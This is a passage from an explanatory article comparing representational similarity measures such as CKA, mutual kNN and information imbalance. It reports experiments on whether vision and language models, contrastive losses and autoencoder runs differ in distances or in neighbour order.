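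| Measure | Pairs of inputs that count | What it keeps | What it ignores | Effect of one increasing function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | all pairs | squared distances, up to a common factor | position, rotation and overall scale | score can change |
| CKNNA | near neighbours in both representations, with each one's own neighbours in the normalisation | centred similarities of those pairs | other pairs, except through the average used in centring | score can change |
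| Mutual kNN | each input and its $k$ nearest neighbours | which neighbours are on both lists | distances, order within the list, and ranks beyond $k$ | none |
| Information imbalance, A to B | each input and its nearest neighbour in A | that neighbour's rank in B | distances, and the input's other neighbours in A | none |

Mutual kNN and the information imbalance would stay the same even if each input's distances went through a different increasing function.

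### Do real models differ only in this way?

If vision and language models ranked distances in the same order, an increasing function could turn one model's distances into the other's. Shi and colleagues tested this on their 136 pairs by fitting more and more flexible functions to the squared distances. Rescaling accounted for a median of 68% of the discrepancy at both the middle and the last layer. Adding a constant accounted for a further 19% at the middle layer and 15% at the last. Allowing any increasing function added about 0.1% or less. Fitting a separate function for each input added about 3%, which left 10% to 12% unexplained.

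A curved stretch therefore explains almost none of the difference between these models. The added constant matters more, and it can also change CKA without changing the order of distances. But the difference that neither explains means the models order distances differently, which is consistent with their low neighbour overlap.

In theory, the choice of training objective can produce a pure stretch, where pairs keep the same order of similarity but are spaced differently. InfoNCE, a common contrastive loss, leads to the same inner products as in Huh and colleagues' idealised world. Up to scale and an added constant, each inner product is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two observations occur together and how often they would by chance. The spectral contrastive loss leads to the ratio itself. For pairs that occur together 5 and 25 times as often as chance, the logarithms are 1.6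 and 3.2, while the ratios are 5 and 25.

Shi and colleagues prove a version of this for a small artificial world in which all vectors have length 1. If $D$ is the squared distance that InfoNCE learns at temperature $t$, a setting of the loss, the spectral loss learns

$$g(D) = 2\left(1 - e^{-D/(2t)}\right)$$

With enough data, the two learners rank all distances in the same order, while CKA between them stays below 1. In a test with eight inputs, the two learners' complete orders matched in none of 96 pairs with up to 268 million training examples, but in 94 pairs with 17 billion. The distances themselves still differed with a trillion examples.

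The prediction failed for real networks trained on 500,000 small images. All 64 pairs trained with the two losses had different neighbours, not just different distances, and an increasing function removed only 15% of the discrepancy that remained after rescaling and adding a constant. The theorem shows that models can share order without sharing distances, but it does not explain how these networks differ.

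Distances can also differ between two runs with the same objective. Shi and colleagues trained linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction step can undo any invertible linear map of the compressed representation, so the task does not determine the distances. Without a penalty on large weights, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any finite sample size met the preset tolerance for neighbours, distances or CKA. With the penalty, pairs agreed reliably on all three from about 4,000 examples. Different distances may therefore reflect an arbitrary feature of training rather than different information about the world.

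Vision and language models share some usable distance structure. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Schnaus and colleagues, who rotated the vectors of one model to fit those of the other without knowing which caption belonged to which image. On average, about 15% of the candidates ranked ahead of the correct match, compared with 50% for random guessing and 0.06% for CLIP, which was trained on matching pairs. Across four collections of captions, debiased CKA predicted this method's success better than mutual kNN at $k = 10$, TSI or QSI.
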